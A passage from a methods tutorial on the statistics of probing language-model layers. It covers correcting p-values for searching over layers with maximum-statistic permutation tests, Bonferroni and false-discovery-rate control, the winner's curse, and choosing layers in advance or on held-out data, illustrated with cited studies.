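In one version of this test, the models read the same prewritten answer in every role, so differences in the answers could not explain the order. The average scores still followed the levels, with a rho of 0.925 in Qwen. But in a regression on the individual scores, the terms involving level explained only 3.6% of the variation that tone and domain left unexplained, compared with 94% at the end of the role description. At that earlier position, formal language also raised the score of a level 3 actor by 3.9 units, compared with 2.2 for moving up one level.

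The main experiment has a related weakness. Three of the five prompt wordings stated the role's level, and many role descriptions mentioned scale, such as decisions "affecting millions". The order held under every wording, but the models did not have to infer scale from the role's name alone.

### A probe for states of mind

In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) tested a probe in a way that avoids the built-in agreement. The items were 636 short sentences, each assigned a score from −5 to 5 and one of seven ordered tiers, from "collapse" (despair and self-blame) to "unity" (compassion and peace). Zhao used four models that turn a sentence into a single vector, plus the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 24.

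Zhao's probe for the scores was ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Zhao trained it on 80% of the sentences, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. It explained between 63% and 79% of the variance in the held-out scores. Zhao then shuffled the scores 200 times, repeating the training and testing on the same splits each time, and ran the same kind of test on a classifier of the seven tiers. No shuffle matched the real result in any of the five models, so every p-value was 1/201, or 0.005.

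The tests show that what the probes learned carries over to new sentences, but part of it may be vocabulary. A probe that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs explained 44% of the variance in the scores. The ranking is also less external than the blinded ratings of social roles, because the sentences were written for this dataset and the higher tiers tend to use more contemplative phrasing. A probe could pick up that style without representing states of mind.

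Zhao also removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. In Qwen, the share of variance in the scores that the probe explained fell from 78% to 27%. Removing a direction learned from shuffled scores barely changed this share. The real direction accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in Qwen's activations, and between 1.6% and 3.6% in the other models, so a check limited to PC1 could easily have missed it.

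Zhao chose layer 24 after comparing several layers on the same annotations. That comparison was not repeated for each shuffle, so the p-value for Qwen does not account for the choice of layer.

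## Choosing the layer after seeing the results

In the six-item example, the analyst fixed one layer beforehand, and a rho of 0.886 gave a two-sided p of 0.033. Now suppose the model has 24 layers, and the analyst computed rho at all of them and reported the highest, 0.886. The p-value of 0.033 is then wrong, because it is the probability that one particular layer would match the ranking this closely by chance, whereas the analyst would have reported a match at any of the 24.

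### The best of 24 layers

If each of M independent layers has probability p of matching this closely by chance, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If an analyst searches 24 layers whose axes have nothing to do with the ranking, and each layer has a 0.033 chance of reaching an absolute rho of at least 0.886, the probability that at least one does is about 0.56. The table gives the probabilities for other numbers of layers.

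| Independent layers searched | Best absolute rho is 0.886 or higher | At least one perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 24 | 0.56 | 0.065 |
| 72 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

Searching two independent layers is enough to raise the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 24 layers even a perfect match is not significant. Searching over layers weakens the test less when there are more items. With 45 items, a single layer needs an absolute rho of about 0.29 to reach 0.05, and the best of 24 independent layers needs about 0.45, which a good axis can still exceed.

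Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied the same inflation in comparisons between two models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the most similar pair. Gröger and colleagues show that if the models are unrelated, the expected best score is at most

μ + Cσ√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score of one pair, σ measures how much chance scores vary, M is the number of pairs and C is a constant. The bound grows slowly, but it keeps growing. When they filled two artificial models with random numbers, the best score was higher with 128 layers each than with two. A deeper model can therefore seem to match a ranking better than a shallow one just because it has more layers to search.

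The layers in that simulation were independent. In a real transformer, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so they tend to rank the items similarly. The best of 24 similar layers is less likely to reach a high correlation by chance than the best of 24 independent ones, so the correct p-value for the example is between 0.033 and 0.56.

### The maximum-statistic correction

A permutation test can find where in that range the p-value falls, provided that it repeats the search in every shuffle:

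1. Compute the absolute rho between the scores and the ranking at every layer, and record the largest, M₀.
2. Shuffle the ranks among the items once.
3. Compute the absolute rho with this shuffled ranking at every layer, and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times to get the maxima M₁ to M_B.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffled maxima that are at least M₀) / (B + 1).

The test compares the best correlation across layers under the true ranking with the best correlation across layers under each shuffled ranking. PC1 doesn't depend on the ranking, so the analyst can compute the scores at each layer once and reuse them for every shuffle. If the axis does depend on the ranking, the analyst has to rebuild it at every layer in every shuffle.

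This test controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive anywhere in the search. Gröger and colleagues credit the procedure to Westfall and Young (1993) and also cite Nichols and Holmes (2002), who wrote about it for brain imaging. Brain researchers needed it early because a scan can contain many thousands of locations. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* gives the same steps for the largest t-statistic in a scan and refers readers to Nichols and Holmes for examples with one subject and with several. *Sample size estimation for local hypothesis testing of functional data* credits the procedure to an earlier paper by Holmes and colleagues, and notes that the procedure is slower than the standard formulas but does not assume normally distributed data.

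Gröger and colleagues say they were the first to apply the correction to comparisons of neural network representations. Later in 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* used it with 500 shuffles for each pair of models, taking the maximum over all pairs of layers for each shuffle.

### One shuffle for all layers

Step 3 uses the same shuffled ranking at every layer. The six-item example shows why this matters, because it is small enough to count every possible ranking.

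Each layer puts the six items in some order. Of the 720 possible rankings, 24 have an absolute rho of at least 0.886 with that order. The corrected p-value is the fraction of the 720 rankings that reach this threshold for at least one layer. If all 24 layers give the same order, the same 24 rankings reach it for every layer, and p stays at 0.033. If the layers give unrelated orders, about 400 rankings reach it for at least one layer, and p is about 0.56.

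Suppose there are only two layers. The first gives the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 5, as before. The second also swaps items 1 and 2, which lowers its rho to 0.829. For each layer, 24 of the 720 possible rankings would give a correlation at least as strong as the first layer's rho, in either direction. Sixteen of these rankings are the same for both layers, so there are 32 in total and the corrected p is 32/720, or 0.044. Two unrelated layers would have given 0.066, so the similarity between the layers keeps the result under 0.05 here.

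If the analyst shuffled the ranking separately for each layer, a shuffled ranking that happened to match layer 11 would no longer tend to match layer 12 as well. The test would treat the layers as independent and return about 0.56 even if all 24 gave the same order. Brain researchers use a shared shuffle for the same reason. *Prioritizing spatial accuracy in high-resolution fMRI data using multivariate feature weight mapping* applied each shuffle to all locations in the brain, which preserved the correlations between neighbouring ones.

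### How much the correlation helps

In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search over real layers produces a false positive. They studied Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. At each of its 48 main blocks, they trained a linear probe to identify the parts of a protein that line a pocket where another molecule can bind. They then shuffled the pocket labels within each protein 100 times, using the same shuffle at every block, and used the shuffled scores to set a 5% threshold for each block.

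Between 68% and 71% of the shuffled runs, depending on the group of proteins, crossed the threshold at one or more of the 48 blocks, so the false positive rate was around 70% instead of 5%. If the blocks had been independent, the rate would have been about 91%. Because the blocks were correlated, searching all 48 was equivalent to searching 22 to 24 independent ones.

If the 24 layers in the six-item example were correlated to the same degree, they would behave like about 12 independent layers, and the corrected p would be about 0.33. These figures are rough, because the effective number of layers depends on the threshold and refitting a probe at every block adds noise. PC1 scores from averages over many texts may agree more closely from layer to layer.

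A match that appears at several layers in a row can still be luck. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues tested this, between 12% and 17% of their shuffled runs crossed the threshold at three consecutive blocks, compared with about 0.5% expected for independent blocks. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so a chance match at one layer often shows up at the next two. Requiring five consecutive blocks lowered the rate to between 4% and 7%.

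The three-layer rule can also mislead an analyst about where a concept first appears. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated artificial data with 65 stages and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring ones, and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. The three-layer rule put the start of the signal at stage 1, while the five-layer rule correctly put it at stage 20. The right length depends on how many layers there are and how strongly they are correlated. The analyst can find it by using shared shuffles and counting how often shuffled rankings produce a run at least as long as the observed one. Separate shuffles make the test for a single best layer too strict, but here they would err in the other direction, by making long runs look much rarer than they are.

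### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the best layer's p-value by the number of layers searched. In the example, this gives 24 × 0.033, or 0.80, which would be the p-value if each layer covered 24 rankings and no two layers shared any. Overlap can only reduce the total number of rankings covered, so the correction is valid however the layers are related. Whenever layers overlap, it is stricter than the maximum-statistic correction.

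The choice of correction can determine whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. If one layer matches the six-item ranking perfectly, the Bonferroni correction gives p = 24 × 2/720, or 0.067. A perfect match gives the lowest possible p, so no result from six items and 24 layers can pass. Under the maximum-statistic correction, a shuffled ranking does as well as the real one only if it exactly matches some layer's order or its reverse. This gives p = 2k/720, where k is the number of different orders among the layers (counting an order and its reverse as one), so p is 0.05 or lower if k is no more than 18.

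The Bonferroni correction also needs more shuffles when the analyst samples them at random. With B shuffles, no layer's p-value can be lower than 1/(B + 1), so a search of 24 layers needs at least 479 shuffles before any corrected p-value could reach 0.05. A search of 1,089 locations, as many as Robbani examined, would need 21,779. The maximum-statistic test produces one p-value for the whole search, so its smallest possible value does not depend on how many places the analyst searched.

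### Layers with different chance levels

Comparing raw maxima is fair only if chance produces similar scores at every layer. This is true of Spearman's rho when the scores come from PC1 and none of them tie. The ranks of six scores are then the numbers 1 to 6 at every layer, so shuffling the known ranking produces the same distribution of rhos at each layer.

For many other measures, the null distribution can differ from layer to layer. Pearson's correlation depends on the spacing of the scores, which varies between layers. An axis built from the top and bottom groups of the ranking agrees more closely with shuffled levels at layers where the item vectors vary along more directions. A probe may fit random labels better at one layer than at another.

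Suppose that shuffled rankings give correlations above 0.3 only 5% of the time at layer 5, but above 0.6 5% of the time at layer 20. A correlation of 0.5 at layer 5 would be well above chance for that layer. A test on raw maxima would still treat it as unremarkable, because most of the largest shuffled values would come from layer 20. The test would not produce too many false positives, but it would miss real matches at layers where chance correlations are low.

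The remedy is to put all layers on the same scale before taking the best. Let T(ℓ,b) be the result at layer ℓ in shuffle b, with b = 0 for the real ranking. The analyst ranks each result among all B + 1 results from the same layer:

p(ℓ,b) = (the number of results at layer ℓ that are at least T(ℓ,b)) / (B + 1)

The analyst then takes the smallest of these values across the layers for each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as low as the smallest value from the unshuffled data. This needs many shuffles, because with few, too many of the smallest values tie.

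Rahimimovassagh and colleagues set a separate threshold at each block in case the probes' ability to fit shuffled labels changed with depth. But within each group of proteins, the thresholds differed by only about 0.003 across all 48 blocks, so one common threshold would have worked nearly as well.

A dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, shows what can happen when chance levels do differ. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. They rescaled each pair's best score as

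(T − τ) / (1 − τ)

where T is the best score over all pairs of layers and τ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima. Scores below τ became zero. Before this correction, a measure of overall similarity called linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, they increasingly agree on which items are close together, but that there is little evidence of convergence in overall geometry.

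Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA is higher at layers whose activations vary along more directions, so these layers largely determine τ, even if the best real match is at another layer. For the original LLaMA models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict a drop like this from the features of each model alone. When they applied the correction at a fixed layer, in the middle of the language model or at its end, the trend kept its sign. Their objection concerns the size of the corrected scores. A p-value from the maximum-statistic test is still valid, although the test may miss real effects.

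### Repeating the whole search

A common shortcut is to find the best layer with the real ranking and then shuffle the ranking at that layer only. This gives the uncorrected p-value, because it compares the real ranking's best correlation from 24 layers with shuffled correlations from only the layer chosen for the real ranking.

To study the effect of choosing an analysis after seeing the results, Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated health studies that use data from phones and wearable sensors. Each simulated study had 40 participants and no real link between the sensor data and the participants' health. Alve tried one, four or eight ways of analysing the data, kept the most successful, and applied two permutation tests with a threshold of 0.05. One test refitted only the chosen analysis in each shuffle, and the other repeated the whole search.

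| Analyses tried | False positive rate, only the winner shuffled | False positive rate, search repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 8 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

With one analysis there is nothing to choose, so the two tests are identical. With eight, the shortcut rejected a true null hypothesis almost five times as often as it should, because it compared the result with too low a threshold. Alve measured success by the probability that the analysis gives a randomly chosen ill participant a higher score than a healthy one, which is 0.5 by chance. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.667 when only the winning analysis was refitted and 0.719 when the whole search was repeated.

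Alve ran only 25 to 30 simulated studies for each row. The rate of 0.100 for four analyses is three false positives in 30 studies. A valid test would produce three or more about 19% of the time, so that row is weak evidence on its own. The rate of 0.240 is six false positives in 25 studies, and a valid test would produce six or more only about 0.1% of the time.

*RAEGL* (Guo, 2026), a paper about whether to adjust economic forecasts by region or income group, gives the mathematical reason for repeating the search. The guarantee behind a permutation test requires the analyst to treat the real labels and every shuffle in exactly the same way. Searching for the best candidate again for each shuffle meets this requirement. If the analyst instead chooses the best candidate for the real labels and tests that same candidate on every shuffle, only the real labels have influenced the choice, so the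 proof does not cover the test.

Guo chose the adjustment using one set of years and tested it on later ones, but the same countries, with the same regions, appear in both periods. A quirk of one country can therefore influence both the choice and the test. Testing on data from new countries would avoid this problem. The same problem can arise if an analyst chooses a layer using one set of stories about emotions and tests it on new stories about the same emotions.

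In Guo's own simulation, however, repeating the search made hardly any difference. Among 240 datasets with no real effect, the test gave 10 false positives when it repeated the search and 12 when it kept the original winner. This is probably because there were only six candidates and Guo chose among them using data from separate years. Alve's result is a better guide for an analyst who picks a layer and tests it on the same data.

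The method of shuffling labels affected Guo's results far more. Those 10 rejections (4.2%) came from shuffles that gave each country one new label for all years. When Guo shuffled the labels separately within each year, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 178 of the 240 datasets (74%), even though it still repeated the search. Likewise, repeating the search over layers will not fix a test of a concept axis that shuffles near-synonyms as if they were unrelated.

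Repeating the whole analysis for every shuffle can take a lot of computing time, so researchers sometimes leave out a step. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) describes models that predict brain responses. The researchers retrained these models for each of 1,000 shuffles, but to save time they reused a tuning setting they had chosen with the real labels. The setting was therefore chosen to suit only the real data, which would tend to make the p-values a little too small. Reusing one such setting probably matters less than reusing a layer chosen from dozens.

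The test should also allow for variation in anything else the analyst estimates from the data. In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) used probes to look for signs that a model had seen test questions during training. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from the results and at first kept that baseline fixed in every shuffle. However, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. Allowing for this variation raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun's test did not need a correction for the choice of layer because it combined all the layers into one number with weights fixed in advance.

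### What the false discovery rate answers

Some studies that test many layers control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the layers they report. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values of the m layers from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k × 0.05 / m

and reports the k layers with the smallest p-values. If the layers are independent, or positively correlated in certain ways, then on average no more than 5% of the reported layers are false positives.

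This procedure suits an analyst who wants to map the layers where an axis matches a ranking and can tolerate a few mistakes. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) uses it to find the depths at which models treat content words differently from function words, depending on their position in the text. As a second safeguard, the study reports a depth only if the difference is significant and has the same sign in all four models. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) also applies the procedure across layers. For some tests, it first divides each model into five depth ranges to reduce the number of comparisons.

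Controlling the false discovery rate does not justify singling out one layer from the list. If the analyst reports 20 layers and one is a false positive, 5% of the list is wrong, which meets the usual standard. But if the false positive is the earliest layer, and the analyst names it as the place where the concept emerges, the study's main claim is wrong.

Reporting a match at many layers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the six-item example, a p-value of 0.033 passes only if at least 16 of the 24 layers have p-values that low, because 16 × 0.05/24 is 0.033. If all 24 layers gave the same order, they would all pass, and a paper could report a match at 24 layers even though the evidence would be no stronger than a match at one layer.

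### Components, token positions and prompts

Layers are often only one part of the search. An analyst may also try the first three principal components, compare the last token with the average over all tokens, and test four wordings of the prompt. With 24 layers, that makes 24 × 3 × 2 × 4, or 576 combinations. The same correction applies, with the analyst testing each shuffled ranking against all 576 combinations and recording the largest absolute rho.

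Singh's correlation of 0.81 for the digits, the best of three components, shows the cost of a small search. For ten items, a rho of 0.81 has a two-sided p of about 0.008. Scores on different components of the same data are uncorrelated, so it is reasonable to treat them as roughly independent chances:

1 − (1 − 0.008)³ ≈ 0.024

The corrected p is still below 0.05. The absolute rho needed to reach 0.05 rises from 0.65 for one component to about 0.76 for the best of three. If an analyst had also picked the best of 24 independent layers, there would have been 72 combinations of component and layer to choose from, and the corrected p would be about 0.45.

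In larger searches, chance alone can produce correlations that would look meaningful in a paper. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention mechanism. Across the shuffles, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46.

The correction changes the p-value but not the reported rho. The best of many layers stands out partly because noise favoured the ranking there, so its rho will usually be too high even when the match is real.

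### Choices that nobody recorded

To repeat a search, the analyst needs to know every layer it included. Suppose a notebook lists three layers, and the best has a p-value of 0.01. Treating them as independent gives a corrected p-value of 0.03. If the analyst had actually tried 12 layers and deleted nine disappointing ones, the correct figure would be 0.11, but no one could tell that from the remaining data.

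Even a complete list of the analyses may not be enough to repeat the search on shuffled rankings. An analyst might start at layer 12, find a weak match, switch from the last token to an average over tokens, and then drop an emotion word that seems ambiguous. Each decision depends on the previous result. With a shuffled ranking, the analyst might have found a strong match at layer 12 and stopped, or dropped a different word. Repeating the search would require a rule for what the analyst would have done in each case, and no such rule exists.

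The same problem arises when an analyst plans to try layers until one matches and the first one does. The analyst has run only one test but would have tried the other layers if it had failed, so the chance of eventually reporting a false match is the same as for someone who searched all 24.

Alve states that the test accounts for every choice that is part of a fixed, written procedure, but cannot correct for choices made in response to earlier results while developing that procedure. Alve accepts only two remedies for such choices: registering the analysis in advance or testing it on a new group of participants.

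## Fixing the layer in advance or scoring it on held-out data

A maximum-statistic test corrects the best layer's p-value, but that layer's rho is usually still too high. An analyst can avoid this problem by fixing the layer before seeing any results. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the layer on one part of the data and measure rho on another, average over all layers, or use an estimator that accounts for the selection of the layer.

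### Why the best layer's correlation is too high

Suppose each of 24 layers has a true correlation of 0.5 with a ranking, meaning the correlation that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. With only 45 items, chance typically moves each layer's observed correlation up or down by about 0.1. If these errors are independent across layers, the highest of the 24 observed correlations averages about 0.7. An analyst who reports it overstates the true correlation by about 0.2, a bias known as the winner's curse.

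In a real model, a lucky set of items tends to raise rho at many layers at once, so choosing the best layer inflates rho less. If the errors at any two layers correlate at 0.9, the highest rho among the 24 layers averages only about 0.57.

Ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable after selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated picking the best of many candidates and computing a standard 90% confidence interval from its result. The interval contained the candidate's true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, 78% of the time with medium effects and 89% with strong ones. When one candidate is far ahead, it is picked almost every time, so luck has little influence on the choice. Near-ties are normal among neighbouring layers, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that bias is largest with near-ties,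 small samples and noisy measurements.

Brain researchers argued about this in studies that correlated personality with brain activity. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* recounts Vul and colleagues' argument that many published correlations were "puzzlingly high" given how unreliable both measurements were. Researchers had picked brain locations that passed a threshold and then analysed the same data from those locations again, which Makin and Orban de Xivry call circular analysis or double dipping. A rho well above the ceiling set by the reliabilities of the two measurements should raise the same suspicion about a concept axis.

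The size of the effect varies a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of electrical brain recordings, compared picking the best stage of each model on the test data with picking it on separate validation data, for 36 combinations of model, benchmark and trained or random weights. Using validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, an intermediate stage had seemed to beat the model's output but turned out to be worse. The same kind of comparison in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which trained probes at 12 layers of each model, gave a difference of only 0.001 to 0.019.

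Choosing the best layer also distorts comparisons between methods. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used fixed word vectors to separate sentences about pain from matched controls. A pain sentence scored above a control 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for 25 language models. The language models' figures came from the best of many layers, and word vectors have no layers, so this choice may explain part of the gap.

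### Fixing the layer with a depth rule

The simplest solution is to choose the layer in advance, usually as a fraction of the model's depth. The test can then use every item and needs no correction for searching over layers. However, the concept may be clearer at a different layer.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses a layer 0.44 of the way through each of three models, and also checks ten depths. Averaged over three concepts, the chosen layer's score was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, the scores for any one model and concept varied by at most 0.04, so almost any layer in that range would have worked.

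The researchers disclose that this check had its own selection problem. For each layer, they had used the same held-out data to pick the best of six directions and to report its score. They argue that this favoured every layer equally. To test this, they picked the direction on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other. The chosen layer's score was still within 0.006 of the best layer's in every case.

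A layer that suits one measurement can be poor for another. In the LLaMA model, steering towards truthfulness raised the model's preference for true answers by 0.46 at layer 10, 0.33 at the chosen layer 14 and 0.01 at layer 28. The researchers also tested whether any direction steered at least 10% more strongly than the plain difference between the averages for true and false answers. For truthfulness in the Qwen model, the test failed at the chosen layer, where the gain was 9.6%, but passed at six of the other nine layers. An analyst who chose the layer after seeing these results could easily have reported a success.

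A single fixed setting can also make a model look less capable than it is. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests whether a model can report changes that researchers inject into its activations. The model answered correctly 37.7% of the time at one fixed combination of layer and strength, and 89.6% of the time when the researchers selected the injection setting. The researchers report that they chose the fixed setting after looking at results from the full range, so it was not specified in advance.

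### Carrying a layer over from another study or model

Depth rules often come from earlier work. Barenholtz tested whether probes could locate places on a continent left out of their training data. The available training set covered every continent, so choosing a layer on it would have let the left-out continent influence the choice. Barenholtz therefore used layer 19 of 32, the 60% depth that Gurnee and Tegmark had used in their original study of the same places. That study also used Llama-2 models, so the rule was not completely independent of the data. But the probes did worse than guessing the average location, so the choice of layer is unlikely to have overstated the match.

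A layer chosen for one model may not be the best layer for another. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) recommends choosing a layer for each model separately, because the pattern of scores across layers differed so much between models. The paper reports the layer that scored best for each model on the held-out data itself, and states that this measures the strongest signal rather than how well a selection method performs. For practical use, it recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set of examples.

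An analyst could also compromise by searching five layers around the carried-over one and applying the maximum-statistic correction to those five. *Improved estimates for the role of grey matter volume and GABA* describes a similar approach in brain imaging, a replication that tested the exact coordinates from earlier studies and also searched within 15 mm of them. The correlation at the exact coordinate probably underestimates the strongest correlation, because the location of the strongest one varies a little between samples, while the peak of the search probably overestimates it.

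Moving to a new model does not remove luck that comes from the choice of items. If a set of 45 emotion words happens to produce a high rank correlation at a certain depth in one model, it may do the same at a similar depth in another model trained on much of the same text.

### Choosing on some of the data and scoring on the rest

When data are plentiful, an analyst can set some aside for choosing the layer. For the main tests, Barenholtz trained probes on 80% of the training data, picked the layer whose probe did best on the other 20%, retrained at that layer on all the training data and scored the result once on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing among 32 layers in a similar way, by cross-validation within the training data.

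Rankings usually have so few items that splitting them makes a real match noticeably harder to detect. If an analyst uses 22 of 45 items to choose the layer and 23 to score it, the rho needed for a p-value of 0.05 rises from 0.29 to about 0.41, and the choice of layer becomes less reliable. With ten items split into two fives, only a perfect order reaches that p-value. The maximum-statistic test uses every item and is usually more likely to detect a real match, but splitting gives a less biased rho. An analyst can therefore take the p-value from the maximum-statistic test and the estimate of rho from the held-out items.

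Holding out prompts instead of items reduces statistical power less, because every item stays in both parts of the split, but it removes only the chance agreement with the ranking that is specific to certain wordings.

Near-copies on both sides of a split can make the held-out score misleading. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contains pairs of almost identical texts with opposite labels. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, well below chance, when a random split put one member of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data, but 56% when the split kept pairs together. Near-synonyms in a ranking should also be kept together.

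### Comparing distances instead of positions

Robbani's study of demographic groups in Mistral-7B shows how much these methods can change a result. It compares two tables of distances rather than an axis and a ranking. The survey distance between two groups is the Wasserstein distance between their answers to a question, averaged over up to 300 questions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's. The model distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for two prompts that state the groups' identities. Robbani then computes Spearman's rho between the survey and model distances, separately for each pair of attributes.

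This approach can detect structure that a single axis cannot represent. For example, three groups that disagree equally with one another form an equilateral triangle, which does not fit on a line. The approach also does not require choosing a sign. However, a high rho does not identify a direction to use for monitoring or steering.

The number of distances also makes the sample look larger than it is. The 18 groups defined by age and party have 153 distances between them, but each group appears in 17 of those. A permutation test therefore has to shuffle the groups and rearrange the whole table of distances to match, instead of shuffling the 153 distances separately.

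The 1,089 locations are 1,024 attention heads, 33 points in the residual stream and the outputs of 32 feed-forward networks. When the groups were shuffled, the best head's score averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the attributes. With the real groups, the best head exceeded the 5% threshold, which ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, for all six pairs of attributes, with p-values of 0.0155 or less.

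To get a less biased rho, Robbani chose the head on three prompt wordings and scored it on the fourth, rotating through all four. Robbani also chose the head on a random half of the groups, scored it on the other half, and took the median over 200 such splits. The last column is the average over all 1,024 heads, calculated from the paper's averages for each quarter of the model.

| Attributes | Best head | Held-out wording | Held-out groups | Average of all heads |
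|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The result falls by 15–20% for age and party and by 29–53% for race and religion. This difference fits what statisticians would expect from near-ties between heads. No head ranked first in more than 22 of the 200 splits for race and religion, while one head ranked first in 87 for religion and party.

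Only part of the drop comes from the winner's curse. The best-head values use activations averaged over four wordings, whereas the held-out-wording values use one wording at a time, which is noisier. A head chosen using half the groups can also be worse than one chosen using all of them. The held-out values may therefore be slightly too low for the head chosen on the full data.

The search gave attention heads an advantage over the residual stream because it could choose from 1,024 heads but only 33 residual-stream locations. When Robbani applied the same held-out selection to both, the heads' lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 for race and religion, and from 0.07 to 0.03 for education and income. Heads were still clearly ahead for five of the six pairs of attributes.

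Robbani then repeated the whole search in Qwen3-8B. The best head for age and party reached 0.78 but only 0.49 on held-out wordings, close to the 0.52 that the same held-out procedure gave in Mistral. Five pairs of attributes again passed the maximum-statistic correction, but the pair of race and religion did not (p = 0.15).

### A head fixed after it was noticed

Robbani also tested one head, number 16 in layer 11, on all six pairs of attributes without choosing a new head for each pair. Rho was between 0.33 and 0.67, and every p-value was below 0.001. Robbani describes the head as fixed in advance, but also acknowledges that it first drew attention by repeatedly appearing among the ten best for individual pairs. The test therefore used the same data that led to the choice of this head.

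The 0.67 for age and party is well above what the best of 1,024 heads reaches by chance, so it would be significant even if the head had been chosen by searching all of them. The 0.33 for race and religion is below 0.34, the lowest of the six chance thresholds, so it is significant only if the head was fixed in advance.

Robbani reports that all six results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads, but the permutation test can't establish this. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest valid p-value is about 0.001, and multiplying it by 1,024 gives more than 1. It would be better to choose the head using some of the attributes and test it on the others, or on a new survey.

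The Qwen results provide a partial check. One head in Qwen also matches the survey across most of the attributes, but it is in layer 33 of 36, whereas Mistral's is about a third of the way through. Testing Qwen only at Mistral's location would probably have missed it. Only the existence of such a head replicated, and Robbani notes that a preregistered replication has yet to be done.

### Averaging over all layers

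An average over all layers requires no choice of layer, so it avoids the winner's curse. But it measures how widely a match is spread through the model, and it can be low even when the match is strong in a few places. For religion and party, the average over all of Mistral's heads is 0.20, although the held-out values for the best head are 0.50 and 0.52.

For an axis based on PC1, the analyst has to average the absolute values of rho. With 45 items, the absolute values average about 0.12 by chance, so the analyst should compare the result with the same average for shuffled rankings instead of with zero.

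### Estimators that allow for selection

Statisticians can also correct the winner's estimate without setting data aside. One method widens the confidence intervals for all candidates until they are very likely to all contain their true values, including the winner's. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this with a Bonferroni correction and one candidate that was truly the best. The 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate had won. An analyst who picks the wrong layer is therefore more likely to get a misleading interval for it.

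Conditional inference instead takes into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the winner's score Y has true value μ and standard error σ, and the runner-up scored l, then

Y ~ Normal(μ, σ²), restricted to values above l

The analyst looks for the μ at which a winning score would be equally likely to fall above or below the observed one. Suppose the best layer has a correlation of 0.60 over 45 items, the layers are independent, and the calculation uses the Fisher transformation. The corrected estimate is still 0.60 if the runner-up has 0.37, but drops to −0.34 if the runner-up has 0.59. This is because a winning score just above the runner-up's is what we would expect from a layer whose true value is far lower. Neufeld and colleagues warn that the intervals also become extremely wide when the top scores are this close, so the method is poorly suited to neighbouring layers.

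Other methods try to lessen this problem. The intervals in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) approach ordinary ones when the winner is obvious. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds some randomness to the choice of winner and reports shorter intervals than existing methods. Data carving chooses the winner on part of the data, then uses all of it for the estimate, correcting for the choice. It is more powerful than ordinary splitting, but little ready-made software supports it.

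Conditional methods need the exact rule the analyst used for the selection, which informal exploration does not provide. Splitting works whatever the analyst did with the first part of the data, so it is usually the more practical option for a concept axis. In simulations from *Valuing Winners*, splitting brought the bias close to zero. But when one candidate was clearly ahead, the uncorrected estimate often had a smaller average error, because it used all the data.

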